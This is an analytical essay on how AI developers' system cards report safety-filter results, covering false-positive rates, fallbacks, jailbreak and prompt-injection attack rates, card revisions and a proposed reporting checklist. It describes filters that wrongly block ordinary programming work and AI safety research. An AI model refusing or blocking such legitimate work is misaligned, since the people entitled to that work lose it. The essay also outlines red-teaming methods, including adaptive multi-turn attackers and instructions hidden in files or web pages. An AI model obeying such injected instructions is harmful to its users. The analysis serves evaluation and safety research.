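Anthropic made the comparison easier with the next version by putting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, in one benchmark table (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and Anthropic attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards in a footnote. paddo describes the affected tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity, so the gap directly measures how much a filter hinders people doing other work.

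Fallbacks complicate jailbreak results in the same way. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A developer could count these as failures of the whole system or as successes for Fable's filters, which kept the attacker away from the stronger model. Both descriptions are accurate, so a card should give the two counts separately.

### A test designed to cause fallbacks

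The Fable 5 card's much higher figure comes from the simulated misuse investigations, in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 played the investigator. More than half of those conversations included a fallback.

The investigator worked only from instructions that aimed to elicit misuse, and it could take up to 50 actions to get the system to cooperate. Fallbacks are expected during such persistent attempts to get dangerous help, so the result does not estimate how often ordinary users lose access to Fable 5.

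The figure is also an imperfect measure of detection. The filters cover only certain subjects, so they may have correctly let through requests for help with other kinds of misuse. They might also have blocked harmless questions that an investigator asked on the way to a harmful one.

Most of the roughly 440 investigations contained many conversations. Anthropic reports the block rate per turn, per conversation branch and per investigation. This is good practice because readers can see how much of a high rate comes from the length of the test.

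### Exchanges, sessions and people

The length of a session has the same effect in ordinary use. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a session has 100 of them, and each flag is independent. The chance of at least one wrong flag in a session is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

For someone who has 20 such sessions a month, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A developer could publish any of the three figures for the same filter.

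| Unit | Share with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.05% |
| Session of 100 exchanges | 4.9% |
| Person with 20 sessions a month | 63% |

In practice, flags cluster by subject, so the same filter would flag a smaller share of sessions than this on average, but a much larger share of a virologist's sessions.

The 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifier flagged seems to match the figure of less than 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave for Fable 5 only because the example happens to use 100 exchanges. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the average session length, how strongly flags cluster, and what share of them were mistakes.

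Attack rates need the same care, because they can cover either a single request or several attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, so it did not refuse 8.5%. OpenAI also reports 8.5% for a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the model reads during a task, but that figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6%. The matching figures therefore don't show that the model is equally vulnerable to both attacks.

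### Mistakes by whose standard

A false positive rate also depends on what the developer meant to block. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under this definition, blocking an authorised penetration test counts as correct, because the policy forbids such tests for anyone without vetted access.

Suppose a cyber filter blocks 100 requests in a day. Twenty come from criminals, 50 from authorised testers doing work that the policy blocks, and 30 from programmers fixing ordinary faults. The developer counts only the programmers' 30 requests as false positives, because the policy is meant to block the testers' work, but 80 of the blocks stopped legitimate work. Engineers need the false-positive count to improve the classifier, and someone deciding whether the policy is too broad needs the count of all legitimate requests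 blocked.

Anthropic states that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. These comparisons show how the three models rank but not how much they differ.

### Improvements without a starting point

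According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before.

If Fable 5.1 blocked something in 4% of sessions, a 55% drop would bring the rate to 1.8%. If it blocked something in 0.4%, the new rate would be 0.18%. Customers would want to know which is closer to the true rate, because at 1.8% they might still have to plan around the filter.

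The three percentages do reveal something about the mix of blocks. If c is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that were for cybersecurity and the rest were for biology, then

0.60c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.55, so c = 0.75.

About three quarters of the blocks would have been for cybersecurity. The estimate is rough because Anthropic rounded the figures and other subjects may also have caused blocks.

Successive improvements are also hard to combine. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Combined with the later 60% drop from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, this would suggest that Fable 5.2 makes only 16% as many cyber blocks as Fable 5 did. But the first figure counts interventions per session in one product, while the second counts blocks across three products, so the 16% estimate may be badly wrong.

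Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents strong safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. As with the August biology update, readers could check whether the filter became more precise if they had attack success rates for both versions, measured with the same attackers.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI reports jailbreak tests in more detail than Google, but mostly for the model without its filters. OpenAI built one fixed set of attacks by having other models, including its automated attacker GPT-Red, look for prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. The set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity.

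This choice favours Astra. If 100 attacks each worked once on the old model, and each has an 80% chance of working again on either model, the old model has already failed on all 100. A new model with identical weaknesses would fail on only about 80, so it would appear to have improved. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects the older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The company took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attackers. That makes the result more convincing but does not remove Astra's advantage over the older models.

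A second test uses attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the share of cases in which the model resists all n attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would resist all 20 attempts only 36% of the time. Measuring this share at several values of n gives a fairer picture of the risk than a single-attempt rate. It is also better than calculating the share, because a real attacker learns from each failure.

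For refusals, the Astra card plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the result a Pareto improvement, meaning Astra is better on at least one measure and worse on neither. But OpenAI took the harmful conversations from difficult cases in real traffic that its existing models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also ran these tests without the filters, so the chart can't show how often Astra users have legitimate requests blocked.

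Figures for search effort also need context. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That total would be stronger evidence of resistance if the search found its last jailbreak in the first week than if it was still finding them at the end.

### Google's change scores

Google publishes shorter safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports them as changes from the previous model and describes unjustified refusals as low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August, uses the same format. Both cards state that these results come from automated tests, not human evaluation or red-teaming.

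A change score is useful to someone who already knows the old model. For anyone else, a rise of one percentage point in unjustified refusals could mean going from 0.5% to 1.5%, which triples the rate, or from 20% to 21%, which hardly matters. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card also refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the method and the safety policies, so they need at least two documents to understand one result.

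Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest flagship, last updated on October 13, 2026. The table below describes Google's practice in August, and its reporting on the new model may differ.

### The three developers compared

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is a better match for Astra than Fable 5 is, because the Opus 5.5 and Astra cards both came out in September. The table covers the Astra card's refusal and robustness tests, the Gemini 3.7 Flash card's summary of safety results, and the Opus 5.5 card's summary of its cyber and refusal tests. "Absent" means that the information is not in those parts of the cards.

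| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Refusal rates for fixed attacks, and survival rates against adaptive ones | Absent | No critical-severity jailbreak found, attack success rate absent |
| Harmless requests refused | Chart comparing Astra with earlier models | "Low", actual rate absent | "Rarely", filter's false positive rate absent |
| Filters during the tests | Off for refusals and jailbreaks, on for an outside prompt-injection test | Absent | Off for tests of the model as an agent |
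| Outside testers | Gray Swan, for prompt injection | Absent | Absent |
| Effects on researchers' access | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The row on filters matters for Opus 5.5 because the model looks permissive without its production safeguards and strict with them. Without them, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the test but refused malicious requests least often, a shift towards helpfulness at the expense of safety. Anthropic describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's, with a temporarily wider margin while the company works to reduce false positives.

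OpenAI measured Astra's refusals without filters and Anthropic measured Fable 5's with them, so the results are not comparable, even where both companies report that refusals are rare. The independent biology benchmarks avoid this problem because they use the same prompts for every model.

The last row needs a qualification, because Anthropic did test whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would refuse to help with AI safety research, and it published the UK AI Security Institute's figures on the same question. This is the closest any of these companies comes to measuring the effect on researchers, but the tests cover requests for help and leave out people who study the safeguards themselves.

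OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An outside researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts may look like such a user, and could end up testing a stricter model than unflagged users get. The researcher would need to know about the flag to interpret the results. It would be useful for a system card to report how many people OpenAI flags and how many of them are researchers.

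### Revisions after release

Developers also change their cards after publication. The Fable 5 card still has its launch date, June 9, on the cover, but begins with a changelog that lists two rounds of revisions.

The most important change came on June 11, when Anthropic replaced its description of the hidden limits on AI development with a description of a visible fallback. It also removed a footnote on the alignment of models with the old limits and updated the passages on model welfare to clarify which version they concerned. The same day, it corrected several figures labeled Mythos instead of Fable, which mattered because the two names distinguish a model with filters from the same model without them.

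On June 25, Anthropic changed the executive summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Anyone who quoted the summary in the previous two weeks would have reported a higher risk than Anthropic intended.

The changelog is good practice. It gives dates, identifies the changed sections and discloses errors, including a description of a grading change that the published scores did not yet reflect. But it summarises the old text about the hidden limits without reproducing it, so readers who want the original wording have to find an archived copy or a quotation. Keeping every version available would solve this with almost no effort.

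A document's changelog can also omit changes to the system. The last entry in Anthropic's is dated June 25, before the company added a classifier in July and rewrote the biology rules in August. Anthropic does warn that the Fable 5 results in the refusal tables are a snapshot from early June.

Google's index lists February 19 as the date of the last update to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, so the card did not change when the model's refusals jumped between the two BioTIER runs.

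OpenAI has revised the Astra card several times since September 3. It corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test, removed a chart that compared models, and added a warning that an absence of failures does not prove reliability. It also added appendices on other products, so the document now covers several systems with different release dates.

A stable card structure helps people follow changes from one model to the next. The headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, show that Anthropic kept cyber tests, harmlessness and agent safety in the same numbered sections as in June. Readers can find the corresponding tests quickly, though the prompts and graders may have changed.

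### What a comparable report would state

Two developers could keep their own tests and still publish results that outsiders can compare, if each stated the following:

- the date, the service, the system prompt, and the version of the model and of each filter;
- how many prompts it used, on which subjects, and whether it chose them because they had defeated an earlier model;
- the shares of harmless requests that ended in a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal, a block or a fallback, and which model answered;
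- attack success and wrongful refusals at the same settings, with the filters on and again with them off;
- rates per exchange and per session, with the typical length of a session;
- separate results for biology, chemistry and security, where an average over all users hides most of the cost;
- how long attackers had, which tools they could use, and whether the developer changed the filters while they worked;
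- which research features it has withdrawn, how often it refuses safety research, and how many researchers it has suspended or turned away.

The companies already have most of this information. They need session lengths to run their services, and a system that routes requests to another model has to record when it does so.

Developers have a reason to withhold some details about their filters. An attacker could use a table of block rates for 50 narrow topics to find where a filter is weakest, and could use filter version numbers to judge when an old jailbreak might be worth retrying. Publishing rates for broad subjects, such as virology and penetration testing, is much less risky. Developers could give the finer breakdown to outside auditors, who would publish whether the broad figures are accurate.
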